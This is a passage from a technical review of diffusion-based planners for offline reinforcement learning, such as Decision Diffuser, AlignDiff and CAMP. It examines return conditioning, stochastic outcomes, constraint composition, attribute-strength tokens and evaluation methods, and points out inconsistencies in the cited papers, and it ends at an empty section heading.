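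Classifier-free guidance still slightly outperformed selection on the kitchen tasks, where most recordings are far from optimal. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that selection works better when the data contain plenty of near-optimal behavior. This matters for customization because people may ask for something rare. If one plan in 1,000 fits a request, 50 unconditioned samples have only about a 5% chance of including one that fits, while guidance can shift the whole distribution toward such plans. However, *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists poor sample selection, distribution shift and heavy computation among the problems with guidance.

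### Asking for more than the data contain

A user can request a return of 1.5 even if every training label lies between 0 and 1, but the network has no training examples with that label. According to Lu and colleagues, even a fixed target of 1 can lead to unrealistic or unstable plans. One possible reason is that the return still available changes during an episode, while the target stays the same. They tried targets between 0.5 and 1.5 for each task. When they reran Decision Diffuser on the robotic hand, they searched 35 combinations of target return and guidance weight per task. Decision Diffuser averaged 71.2, slightly more than Diffusion Veteran's 69.5. The best target must therefore be found by experiment, and setting a target doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn that return.

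Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how two return-conditioned policies perform as the requested return rises past the best one recorded. Neither policy uses diffusion. RvS is a small network that computes an action from the current state and the requested reward. Decision Transformer reads a sequence of past states, actions and requested returns. On a simulated walker with mostly poor recordings, the return that RvS achieved dropped sharply once the requested return passed a certain point. RvS showed no such drop on two datasets with better recordings, and Decision Transformer showed none on any of the three.

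Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was stable because its attention layers could ignore an unfamiliar return request. To test this, they merged each requested return with the state at the same time step, so that the network couldn't ignore it. Performance then followed the request more closely, but fell quickly when the request went beyond the data. If performance stays flat as the requested return changes, the agent may therefore have stopped responding to the request, which is safer than a collapse in performance but still doesn't give the user what they asked for.

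To work within this limit, Nguyen and colleagues trained more often on high-return trajectories. For RvS, they also randomly raised the return labels of the best trajectories while keeping the recorded actions as targets, so the policy learns to imitate its best recordings when the requested return is too high. Average performance on locomotion tasks rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for Decision Transformer.

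Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a mathematical reason for caution. They study policies that choose actions from the current state and a target return, with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let $H$ be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability, over all starting states, that the recorded behavior reaches the target, and $\delta$ the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome. If the target falls by each reward as the agent collects it, then

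$$\text{target return}-\text{expected return}\;\le\;\delta\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

Suppose there are 10 steps and one outcome in 1,000 is unusual. If half the recordings reach the target, the expected return falls short of it by at most 0.4. If only 1% do, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 10. For a target above every recorded return, $\alpha$ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Without randomness, $\delta$ is zero and the policy meets any target that the data cover.

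Coverage here means covering whole trajectories, which is a demanding condition. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned policies can't in general join the good parts of different trajectories, even with infinite data. Ajay and colleagues present a counterexample of sorts for diffusion planners. They trained Decision Diffuser on 500 paths from A to B and 500 from B to C, with a reward for being close to C, and it generated paths that joined the two. They hypothesize that guidance and low-temperature sampling together act like dynamic programming, the standard way to combine partial solutions. A result from one open maze is weak evidence for this, and Decision Diffuser's score of 3.0 in AntMaze suggests that the ability doesn't extend reliably to harder mazes.

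### When a high return records luck

In a random environment, a trajectory can earn a high return because of a bad decision that happened to turn out well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game that has three actions, each of which appears in a third of the recordings. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The third is also a gamble and never pays exactly 1. Among recordings with a return of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled and won. A policy that imitates those recordings can expect

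$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

even though the safe action would have met the request every time. More recordings don't help because the proportions stay the same. The losing gambles are in the dataset, but their labels say −6, so a policy conditioned on 1 doesn't imitate them and can't learn that the gamble is risky.

Choosing a lower target return helps in some cases. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always returns 0.9 and the other returns 1 with a probability of 10%. Conditioning on 1 always selects the risky action, while conditioning on 0.9 selects the safe one. In another of their examples, no target works. A good action returns 1 with a probability of 90% but makes up only 10% of the recordings, and a bad action returns 1 with a probability of 10% but makes up the other 90%. Successes with each action make up 9% of all recordings,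 so conditioning on 1 selects either action with equal probability. This gives an expected return of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for always choosing the good action, and the only other possible target is 0.

Paster and colleagues show that a policy of this kind can achieve a goal consistently only if filtering the data for that goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Their method, ESPER, changes the labels to satisfy this condition. It learns to group trajectories by what the agent did, so that the groups carry no information about how chance events turned out. Each trajectory then gets the average return of its group, so a gamble gets the same label whether it wins or loses. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a return-conditioned Decision Transformer won about 60% of games at best, and training on 20 times as much data didn't help. With ESPER's labels,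 the same kind of model could win from 30% to 80% of games, depending on the return requested.

Decision Diffuser has the same weakness. In the cube-pushing task, Ajay and colleagues replaced some of the arm's actions with random ones and trained on a separate dataset for each level of randomness. The table gives success rates in percent. CQL is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that learns cautious estimates of future reward.

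| Share of random actions | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| 5% | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| 10% | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| 15% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 |

All three methods get worse, partly because the task becomes harder, but Decision Diffuser also no longer outperforms the other two. A planner that generates only states may have an additional problem because, when conditioned on a high return, it can include a lucky event in the plan as if the agent could choose it. The inverse dynamics model will still output an action.

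This problem doesn't show up in most benchmarks because their dynamics are deterministic or nearly so. In customization, the risk depends on which label the planner is conditioned on. A robot on flat ground mostly controls its torso height. But if recordings labeled "never fell" come from a slippery floor, some may show a robot that walked recklessly and stayed upright by luck.

### Constraints

Ajay and colleagues tested constraints on a point robot, using two circles with the same center. Some training paths were labeled "ends inside the circle of radius 1" and the others "ends outside the circle of radius 0.7". Given either constraint alone, the planner met it every time. Given both at once, a combination absent from the training labels, it ended between the circles in 91.3% of trials. A path that ends 0.8 from the center meets both constraints, so the dataset may well have included suitable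 paths under one label or the other, and only the joint request was certainly new.

To combine constraints, Decision Diffuser adds up one difference for each of them:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,\varnothing,i)+\omega\sum_{j}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,y_j,i)-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,\varnothing,i)\right]$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the labels are independent given the trajectory. This holds at the end of denoising, because a finished trajectory determines whether each constraint is met. A noisy trajectory leaves this uncertain, so the labels can depend on each other. Ajay and colleagues found that the method tolerates some dependence as long as a trajectory exists that satisfies every request. When none exists, the behavior becomes incoherent. Subtracting a difference instead of adding it steers the planner away from meeting a constraint, but the method has no direct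 way to request that at least one of several constraints be met.

In a harder test with a robot arm and four blocks, Ajay and colleagues trained a planner on 10,000 demonstrations, each labeled with one constraint such as "block 1 is higher than block 2", and then asked for three blocks in a given order. They report providing no demonstrations for these combinations of constraints. Success rates are in percent, with a standard error of about 3 points.

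| Request | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint, stacking | 58.0 | 45.6 |
| One constraint, rearranging | 62.7 | 58.9 |
| Several constraints, stacking | 60.3 | not reported |
| Several constraints, rearranging | 67.2 | not reported |

Combining constraints didn't lower the success rate, but about four in ten attempts failed even with a single constraint the planner had trained on.

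Such failures are possible because a label changes the probabilities of trajectories without ruling any out. Guidance aims to sample trajectories in proportion to $p(\tau)\,p(y\mid\tau)^{\omega}$. Suppose two trajectories are equally common, and the model gives the first a 90% chance of meeting the constraint and the second a 10% chance. Plain conditioning favors the first by 9 to 1, and a weight of 2.5 favors it by 243 to 1. The second remains possible, and if the model has misjudged the first, a larger weight makes the planner more likely to choose the wrong plan. Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* that a diffusion planner always has some chance of producing an unreliable plan because sampling is random. Decision Diffuser doesn't check finished plans against the constraint, and a compliant plan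 can still fail in execution. Where a violation could cause injury, the constraint has to be enforced separately from the label.

### Skills

Ajay and colleagues tested skill conditioning on a four-legged robot that could trot, pace (move both legs on one side together) or bound (move the front legs together and then the back legs). They trained the planner on 2,500 demonstrations of each gait, none of which mixed gaits. A separate classifier, trained on the same demonstrations, labeled the gait at each time step of the generated behavior. It labeled 98.2% of time steps as bounding when they asked for bounding alone, and 97.7% as pacing when they asked for pacing alone.

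When both gaits were requested, the classifier assigned 60.1% of the time steps across 1,000 trajectories to one gait and 38.5% to the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which gait got the larger share. The robot switched between the gaits rather than settling into a steady blend. The request didn't include their order or proportions, so a user who wanted the robot to bound first and pace later would have to change the label partway through.

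Ajay and colleagues also tried a simpler way to combine gaits, by giving the network a single label with a 1 for each gait. The robot failed to produce any recognizable gait because the network had never trained on a label with two 1s.

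## Conditioning a planner on attribute strengths

AlignDiff trains its planner on trajectories labeled with a strength for every attribute, and it hides a random selection of these strengths in each trajectory. The planner therefore learns to handle requests for any combination of attributes, from just one to all of them.

### From a request to tokens

Suppose a user wants the Walker to move fairly fast with its torso low, and doesn't care about stride length, leg preference or humanness. With the attributes in the order speed, torso height, stride length, leg preference and humanness, the target and mask are

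$$v=(0.73,\;0.20,\;\cdot\,,\;\cdot\,,\;\cdot\,)\qquad m=(1,\;1,\;0,\;0,\;0)$$

The dots can be any numbers, because the mask hides them. Dong and colleagues define the goal as behavior that makes the total error on the requested attributes as small as possible:

$$\sum_k m_k\,\left|v_k-\hat v_k(\tau)\right|$$

where $\hat v_k(\tau)$ is the strength that the attribute strength model assigns to trajectory $\tau$ on attribute $k$.

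For this request, multiplying the target by the mask would give the network (0.73, 0.20, 0, 0, 0), which is ambiguous because 0 is also a valid strength. A humanness of 0 could mean either that the user wants the least human gait in the dataset or that the user doesn't care about humanness.

AlignDiff instead turns each strength into a token, a whole number that selects a vector from a table of learned vectors. With $V$ levels per attribute, the token for attribute $k$ is

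$$\lfloor \text{clip}(v_k,\,0,\,1-\delta)\cdot V\rfloor+(k-1)V$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and clip limits the strength to the range from 0 to $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is very small. With $V=100$, a speed of 0.73 becomes token 73. A speed of 0.20 becomes token 20, while a torso height of 0.20 becomes token 20 + 100 = 120. The five attributes use tokens 0 to 499 and never share one. Clipping matters only at the top of the scale, where a speed of 1 would otherwise become token 100, which stands for a torso height of 0.

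The program applies the mask after looking up each attribute's vector. A speed of 0 selects the vector for token 0, whose entries are learned and generally nonzero. If the user hasn't requested a speed, the program multiplies the speed vector by 0, so every entry becomes zero. The network therefore receives different inputs for "as slow as possible" and "any speed".

One drawback is that the table has no built-in order, so the network has to learn from data that tokens 73 and 74, which stand for almost the same speed, should have similar effects. The Walker's 100,000 training windows provide an average of 1,000 examples per level of each attribute, but levels near 0 and 1 may have far fewer if the dataset contains outliers.

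### Training with random masks

The masked vectors pass through a self-attention layer, so the representation of each attribute can depend on the others. This is useful because the same speed requires different movements with short steps than with long ones. A linear layer then maps the result to an input for the noise predictor, which also receives the noisy trajectory and the noise level.

The noise predictor is a diffusion transformer, a design that William Peebles and Saining Xie developed for images. Dong and colleagues chose it over a convolutional network like Diffuser's because a transformer relates all time steps to one another in a single pass. They also made the plans long enough for the attributes to show, using 100 time steps for the Hopper and the Humanoid and 32 for the Walker.

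For each training example, the program draws a recorded window with its strengths $v$, a noise level $i$, some noise $\epsilon$ and a random mask $m$. The loss is the usual squared error with two more inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,\,i,\,v,\,m)\|^2\right]$$

The mask keeps each attribute independently with probability $p$. When it hides all of them, the example trains the model to make the unconditioned prediction that guidance needs.

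The paper doesn't give a value for $p$, which strongly affects how many examples train the unconditioned prediction. With five attributes and $p=0.5$, all 32 possible masks are equally common, and about 3% of examples train it. With $p=0.8$, about 0.03% do, compared with 25% for Decision Diffuser.

Random masking during training also determines what happens to attributes the user leaves out. When speed is hidden, the planner minimizes its error by averaging over the speeds of all trajectories that fit the rest of the request. The speed it generates therefore depends on the training data, and a user who wants to keep the current speed has to request it. If most recordings with a low torso are slow, a user who asks only for a low torso will probably get a slow walk. Guidance can strengthen this effect because it exaggerates everything that distinguishes those recordings, including their slowness.

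### From a request to an action

AlignDiff replans at every time step and fixes the first state of each plan, as Diffuser does, but it generates several candidates:

1. Observe the current state and fill $N$ arrays with noise.
2. Denoise each array with DDIM, in 10 steps for the Walker and the Hopper and 20 for the Humanoid. Classifier-free guidance pushes the plans toward the request with a scale of $w=1.5$ ($\omega=2.5$).
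3. Use the attribute strength model to measure each finished plan, and compute its squared distance from the target, $\sum_k m_k\,(v_k-\hat v_k(\tau))^2$.
4. Keep the plan with the smallest distance, execute its first action, and discard the rest.

The paper's text describes step 3 as maximizing this distance, which would select the worst match. The published algorithm minimizes it, which is clearly the intention.

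Squaring the errors can also change which plan AlignDiff executes. Suppose the target is a speed of 0.73 and a torso height of 0.20. One plan has a speed of 0.73 and a torso height of 0.32, and another has a speed of 0.65 and a torso height of 0.27. The first plan has the smaller total error (0.12 against 0.15) but the larger squared distance (0.0144 against 0.0113). AlignDiff would execute the second plan, because squaring penalizes one large error more than two moderate ones.

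Conditioning, including guidance, determines which plans are likely to appear among the candidates. Selection can only choose from those candidates, and it becomes less effective as the user requests more attributes. Suppose there are 10 candidates whose attribute strengths vary independently around the targets with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the user requests one attribute, there is a 99% chance that at least one candidate comes within 0.05 of the target. If the user requests five, the chance that at least one candidate is that close on all five is about 8%. Selection also works poorly when conditioning misses the target. If the user asks for a speed of 0.73 and the candidates cluster around 0.9, few of them will be close to the requested speed.

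Selection can't correct errors in the strength model either, because the same model labels the training data. If it overrates the humanness of a stiff walk, the planner learns to generate stiff walks when users ask for high humanness, and selection then favors them.

No ablation in the AlignDiff paper separates the effect of conditioning from that of selection. Dong and colleagues don't report results with a single candidate plan or with selection among unconditioned plans, and they don't give the value of $N$. Lu and colleagues compared selection with guidance, but only for plans that aimed for high returns. AlignDiff's baselines don't choose among several sampled plans, so selection could account for some of its advantage over them.

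### Testing the design choices

Dong and colleagues tested parts of the design with planners trained on scripted labels. They used an area score, which is higher when behavior matches requests more closely.

To test the encoder, they replaced it with a simple network that receives a 0 for every attribute the user hasn't requested. On the Walker, the score fell from 0.621 to 0.544 (±0.081, a wide margin). They interpret the drop as evidence that the simple network confuses "weakest" with "not requested", but it also lacks the tokens and the attention layer, so the missing mask may not be the cause. A more specific test would give the simple network the mask as an additional input, so that it could distinguish the two cases without tokens, or would compare the two versions only on requests near 0.

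The number of levels per attribute matters less. On the Hopper, the scores were 0.597 with 10 levels, 0.626 with 50 and 0.628 with 100. With 10 levels, speeds of 0.70 and 0.79 have the same token, so conditioning can't distinguish them. Selection still compares each plan with the exact target, which may be why using only 10 levels reduces the score by just 5%. Going from 50 to 100 levels narrows each level from 0.02 to 0.01, but only about 10% of trials had an average error below 0.02, so for most requests other errors are larger than the rounding.

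The remaining test varied the number of denoising steps used for planning.

| Denoising steps | Seconds per action | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.621 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.587 |

Dong and colleagues attribute these figures to the Walker and conclude that 5 steps work almost as well as 10. However, the score for 10 steps, including its margin of error, is identical to the Hopper's score in the main results. The score for 5 steps is identical to the Walker's main score, which they obtained with 10 steps. The first two rows may therefore compare different robots, which makes the table weak evidence that halving the number of steps barely affects performance.

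The times are more consistent, at about 0.029 seconds per denoising step. Real-time control at 30 actions per second would leave 0.033 seconds per action, so planning with 3 denoising steps is 2.7 times too slow, and even a single step would barely fit.

### Faster planners

Dong and colleagues don't name their hardware, so speed comparisons with other planners can only be rough. Still, some planners from 2024 to 2026 are much faster, and others show how a robot can work with a slow planner.

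AlignDiff is slow partly because it makes a new plan for every action. *Muninn* (2026), a method for speeding up trajectory diffusion models, replans 10 times per second on a small drone. A separate program reads positions from the latest plan and sends them to the drone's controller 100 times per second. *SearchDiffusion* (2026) plans routes for a four-legged robot that searches for objects. Its diffusion models take 3.6 to 3.8 seconds per plan on the robot's onboard computer. The delay matters less because the robot moves at no more than 0.2 meters per second and follows up to 16 of the 32 positions in each plan. AlignDiff could also execute several actions from each plan, but would take longer to respond to a new request.

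Another approach is to accept rougher plans and filter out the bad ones. Feng and colleagues combined many sampled plans to identify unreliable ones, which let them cut Diffuser to 6 denoising steps and still outperform the original. Each plan took 0.55 seconds, more than three times faster than before.

Moving plan refinement into training gives much larger speedups. *Amortizing Trajectory Diffusion with Keyed Drift Fields* (2026) does this, and in a comparison with Diffuser on a real drone, the median planning time fell from 242 to 8 milliseconds with about the same success rate (94% against 92%). *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) reports that its method makes decisions significantly faster than Diffuser, Decision Diffuser and Diffusion Veteran on a laptop processor.

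Sampling fewer candidates also saves time, but it can leave the robot without a usable plan. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) sets a deadline of 20 milliseconds per plan. With 512 samples, its planner took 18.75 milliseconds on average, but at five time steps in the test maneuver it found no feasible candidate. With 1,024 samples, it always found one but made only 33 plans per second, or about 30 milliseconds each, which misses the deadline. Choosing $N$ in AlignDiff involves a similar trade-off.

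These experiments measure success at navigation, movement or other tasks, and none uses attribute strengths as input, so they can't show whether a faster version of AlignDiff would still match requests as closely.

### Requests in ordinary English

To turn instructions in words into target strengths, Dong and colleagues use a list of example instructions, each with an attribute and a direction. "Please run faster", for instance, belongs to speed and "increase". Sentence-BERT, a network that converts sentences into vectors, finds the example most similar to what the user typed. The program then changes the target for that attribute:

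$$\text{increase: } v\to\frac{v+1}{2}\qquad\qquad\text{decrease: } v\to\frac{v}{2}$$

The first two speed changes in the Walker demonstration follow this rule. The third instruction, "You can slow down your pace now", should have lowered speed from 0.875 to 0.4375, but the paper reports 0.3875 without explaining the difference.

The size of each change depends on the attribute's current strength. At a speed of 0.9, "faster" adds 0.05 and "slower" subtracts 0.45. "A little slower" and "much slower" have the same effect if they match examples with the same attribute and direction. Starting from a speed of 0.5, "faster" followed by "slower" raises it to 0.75 and then lowers it to 0.375, so the original speed isn't restored.

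As a result, a user may never reach the speed they want. Suppose they start at 0.5, want 0.6, and always give the correct direction. The speed goes to 0.75, 0.375, 0.69, then 0.34, and ends up alternating between about one third and two thirds. The interval-halving search in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* avoids this because it uses earlier answers. It would go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.625 and close in on 0.6.

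The rule also cannot reject an instruction. It always picks the most similar example, so "walk more gracefully" would change one of the existing attributes, even though none of them is gracefulness. Each instruction changes only one attribute, so only one part of "faster, but stay low" would take effect. Dong and colleagues suggest using a large language model to interpret more complex instructions. This could help with degrees and combined requests, but not with new attributes.

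### Learned preferences instead of named attributes

A planner can also learn from comparisons without named attributes. In *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) condition a planner on 16 numbers that have no individual names or meanings. Their method, CAMP, learns these numbers from comparisons between trajectories from several tasks. For a given task, a trajectory with a higher return ranks above one with a lower return, and any trajectory from that task ranks above any from another task. A program makes all the comparisons from task labels and returns, so human judgment enters only through the reward functions.

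An encoder network turns each trajectory into a representation $u$, which consists of the 16 numbers. For every task, CAMP also learns an ideal representation $u^*$. If $u^+$ belongs to the preferred trajectory in a comparison and $u^-$ to the other, part of the training loss is

$$\max\left(\|u^+-u^*\|-\|u^--u^*\|+\delta,\;0\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a fixed margin, and the loss reaches zero once the preferred trajectory is closer to the ideal than the other by at least $\delta$. The planner trains on trajectories paired with their own representations, and at run time it receives $u^*$ for the current task.

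Yu and colleagues also tried to make the planner follow its input more closely. When they increased the return requested from Decision Diffuser on one Hopper dataset, the returns of the generated trajectories didn't rise steadily. They observed that noise predictors often ignore the condition, so they added a reward for mutual information, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about its representation. Measuring this on finished plans would require running the whole denoising process during training. CAMP uses noisy trajectories instead, since noise can only remove information. A small additional network $q$ tries to recover the representation from the predicted noise, based on the inequality

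$$I(\tau^i;u)\;\ge\;H(u)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(u\mid\tau^i)\right]$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H(u)$ measures how much the representations vary. The better $q$ recovers the right representation, the higher this lower bound.

The average in this inequality must pair each trajectory with its own representation, but Yu and colleagues average over trajectories and representations separately in the last step of their derivation. The resulting term is highest when $q$ does not depend on the trajectory, which is the opposite of what they want. The method works as intended only if the code keeps the pairs together, as their description of $q$ suggests.

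The added term helped a lot on two datasets that mix expert and mediocre behavior, raising the score from 79.9 to 104.8 on one walker dataset and from 93.8 to 108.9 on a Hopper dataset. On three other locomotion datasets, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 4 points. Across ten tasks with a robot arm, success rose only from 67.5% to 68.9%, which is within the margin of error. These figures measure the agent's performance, so they are only indirect evidence that it follows its input more closely.

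CAMP is competitive with methods that have access to the true rewards, but doesn't consistently beat them. On the robot-arm tasks, CAMP had a success rate of 68.9%, compared with 76.7% for MTDiff, a diffusion planner that uses rewards and expert demonstrations, and 65.7% for a multi-task version of IQL. With lower-quality data, the rates were 56.2% for CAMP, 44.0% for MTDiff and 56.7% for IQL. On nine single-task locomotion datasets, CAMP averaged 71.6 and IQL 81.6. Changing the sampler made denoising 8.4 times faster, but early results suggested that it also made the trajectories worse.

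The main disadvantage for customization is that users have no control they can understand. They can request the best known behavior for a task, but they can't adjust a number for speed or torso height. Reducing the representation to a single number made performance much worse, so it can't simply be turned into a scale from worse to better behavior.

CAMP's advantage is that adding a task doesn't require retraining the planner. Yu and colleagues kept the planner fixed and learned a new $u^*$ for each of five unfamiliar robot-arm tasks. They still needed recorded trajectories and comparisons from each task, so this isn't zero-shot customization. CAMP succeeded in 35.8% of trials on average. The paper reports averages of 17.8% for MTDiff and 19.9% for IQL, but its per-task results average 25.9% and 23.0%, so CAMP's lead is smaller than reported. That lead also depends heavily on one task, pressing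 a handle, where CAMP succeeded in 76.8% of trials, compared with 60.0% for IQL and 36.7% for MTDiff.

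## How closely the behavior follows the requested attributes

Dong and colleagues tested AlignDiff on the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid against three other methods that accept the same target and mask. They scored the behavior with the attribute strength model and also asked people to judge it. The human test is the stronger evidence, because AlignDiff also uses the strength model to choose its plans.

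### Robots, recordings and competing methods

All the recordings come from agents already trained to move by reinforcement learning. For the Hopper, Dong and colleagues took trained agents from PEDA, a public collection for research on competing objectives, and recorded 5 million time steps. The Humanoid's 4 million steps come from 40 agents trained like the Walker's 32, with randomly chosen target speeds and heights. The Humanoid's attributes are speed, head height and humanness. Nobody deliberately varied humanness or leg preference, so their range depends on the gaits the agents happened to learn.

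The simplest baseline is goal-conditioned cloning, which Dong and colleagues based on RvS. A small network learns to imitate the recorded action from the current state and the request. Their second baseline, sequence modeling, is a Decision Transformer with the requested returns removed and the target and mask placed at the start of the sequence.

The third, TD learning, turns the strength model into a reward as *Relative Behavioral Attributes* does, using a second network that rewards individual time steps for bringing the behavior closer to the target. TD3BC, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that aims for high reward while staying close to the recorded actions, then trains one policy for all targets. This policy needs no retraining when the request changes, but its reward network evaluates one step at a time, which is a disadvantage for attributes such as a limp.

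The networks also differ in size. For the Walker, AlignDiff's noise predictor has 12 transformer blocks of width 384, while sequence modeling uses 3 layers of width 128. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² weights, which gives roughly 21 million weights for AlignDiff and 0.6 million for sequence modeling. Both trained for 500,000 updates. AlignDiff's advantage may therefore come partly from its larger network, not only from diffusion or selection.

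### The area score

In each trial, a program draws a starting state, a target and a mask, and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. The strength model measures the resulting behavior, and the program computes the mean absolute error from the target. After many trials, Dong and colleagues plot the share of trials with an error below each threshold, with thresholds on a logarithmic scale. The area score is the area under this curve, and a larger area means smaller errors.

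If $F(x)$ is the share of trials with an error below $x$, and the largest possible area is scaled to 1, the score is

$$A=\frac{1}{\ln(x_{\max}/x_{\min})}\int_{x_{\min}}^{x_{\max}}F(x)\,\frac{dx}{x}$$

If the thresholds run from 0.01 to 1, an agent with an error of 0.1 in every trial scores 0.5, and one with an error of 0.05 scores 0.65. This threshold range roughly fits the published figures. On the Hopper, about 10% of trials had an error below 0.02 and about 90% had one below 0.1, which would give a score near 0.66, compared with the reported 0.628.

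| Robot | Labels | Cloning | Sequence modeling | TD learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | scripted | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.408 | 0.628 |
| Walker | scripted | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.445 | 0.621 |
| Humanoid | scripted | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.327 |
| Hopper | human | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Walker | human | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.597 |
| Humanoid | human | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.313 |

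With scripted labels, AlignDiff averages 0.525 and the best competitor, sequence modeling, averages 0.388. With human labels, the averages are 0.465 and 0.333. AlignDiff leads in every row, clearly on the Walker but fairly narrowly over sequence modeling on the Hopper with scripted labels. For humanness alone, AlignDiff scores 0.615 on the Walker and 0.396 on the Humanoid, while the best competitors score 0.510 and 0.320.

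The Humanoid results are hard to interpret because a useless agent can score well above zero. Dong and colleagues report that the three competitors failed to learn useful behavior, yet all three score at least 0.25. If the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the thresholds run from 0.01 to 1, an agent that ignores the request and always shows a strength of 0.5 scores about 0.36 on requests for one attribute and 0.33 on requests for two. Both scores are at least as good as AlignDiff's 0.327. If the largest threshold is 0.5 instead, the same agent scores only 0.25 and 0.21. Dong and colleagues don't report results for such an agent, so the area score alone can't establish that AlignDiff follows requests on the Humanoid.

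### Why the area score is partly circular

In these experiments, the same strength model labels the planner's training data, selects the plan that AlignDiff executes, and scores the result. If the model overrates the humanness of stiff walks, AlignDiff generates and selects stiff walks, and the area score counts them as good matches.

The competing methods learn from the same strength model, so they inherit its errors. But only AlignDiff uses the model again at every time step, which gives AlignDiff an advantage on this score. The score is only partly circular, because it depends on what the robot did and not on the plan, so a plan with perfect attributes scores nothing if the robot falls over while trying to follow it.

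A script can replace the learned judge for some attributes. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, use hand-coded functions to label short windows of behavior for both training and evaluation. The agent is still scored on the measure it trained on, but anyone can read the code to see what "fast" means, and a script doesn't have the hidden errors a network can learn. Dong and colleagues could have scored speed and torso height this way, since the physics engine supplies both, but they would still have needed human judges for humanness.

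### Asking people to sort clips

In the human test, people sorted three five-second clips of the robot with one attribute set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They could answer "None" for any clip they couldn't place. For the Walker, they also saw three seconds of earlier movement and its strength on the attribute for reference. 424 people completed 2,160 questionnaires. The table shows how often they sorted the clips correctly, in percent.

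| Robot | Labels | Cloning | Sequence modeling | TD learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | scripted | 0.67 | 80.86 | 36.23 | 85.45 |
| Walker | scripted | 5.86 | 9.72 | 49.49 | 70.23 |
| Humanoid | scripted | 19.88 | 19.88 | 4.02 | 65.97 |
| Hopper | human | 0.00 | 32.78 | 15.56 | 95.24 |
| Walker | human | 4.81 | 2.55 | 59.00 | 93.75 |
| Humanoid | human | 21.82 | 27.66 | 0.00 | 66.10 |

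AlignDiff averages 85.03% with human labels and 73.88% with scripted ones. The best competitors average 24.85% with human labels (TD learning) and 36.8% with scripted ones (sequence modeling), calculated from their table rows. The paper reports 38.47% instead of 36.8%, and two other competitor averages also don't match their rows, but AlignDiff's averages are correct.

A random ordering of the three clips is right one time in six, or about 17% of the time. Several competing methods score far below that, probably because evaluators often answered "None" when the clips looked alike. The clips on Dong and colleagues' project website support this explanation. In the Walker clips for leg preference, the competing method's gait doesn't change with the setting, and in the Hopper clips its jumps reach almost the same height at all three settings.

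For the Humanoid, the human test provides evidence that the area score does not. People sorted AlignDiff's clips correctly about two thirds of the time, so the request does change the behavior in a way they can see. The comparison with the competitors is less certain because, with human labels, each competitor has the same result for all Humanoid attributes together as for humanness alone (21.82, 27.66 and 0.00). AlignDiff has 66.10 for all attributes and 72.88 for humanness. The competitors' combined results may therefore cover only humanness.

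Dong and colleagues don't give margins of error for this test. They prepared 270 sets of clips per algorithm, which makes 2,160 sets across four algorithms and two kinds of labels, so each set probably received one questionnaire. If the sets were spread evenly over the three robots, each percentage is based on about 90 judgments, and a result of 66% has a margin of roughly plus or minus 10 points. AlignDiff's lead on the Walker and the Humanoid is much larger than that, but its lead over sequence modeling on the Hopper is less than 5 points, which is within the margin.

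They also found no significant difference in evaluators' accuracy by gender (p = 0.82) or experience with AI (p = 0.89), and they conclude that the questionnaire was unbiased. That conclusion is too strong, because a badly worded question could mislead everyone equally.

### What sorting leaves untested

Sorting tests whether the strengths are in the right order, but not whether they match the requested values. A planner asked for strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would pass if it produced 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and people could see the differences. A planner that always overshot would also pass under the same condition. The three settings are also far apart, so the test can't show whether people would notice a change from 0.5 to 0.6.

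The Humanoid clips are especially easy to sort by humanness, because the robot collapses at 0.1 and walks on two legs at 0.9, but evaluators still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

Each set of clips also varied only one attribute, and evaluators judged only that one. If a request for a lower torso also slowed the Walker down, nobody would have marked it as an error. The area score covers requests for several attributes, but it leaves out the attributes that the mask hides. Both tests therefore reveal little about whether a user can change one attribute and keep everything else the same.

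*SoGuDiff* (2026), a planner for robots that navigate among people, shows a way to test for such side effects. Its evaluation varied one style setting at a time across 500 simulated scenes and measured the resulting behavior. The settings influenced one another because they all act on the same path. Walking attributes are similarly linked because they depend on the same body. For example, a longer stride is a common way to walk faster.

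### Changing the request during a run

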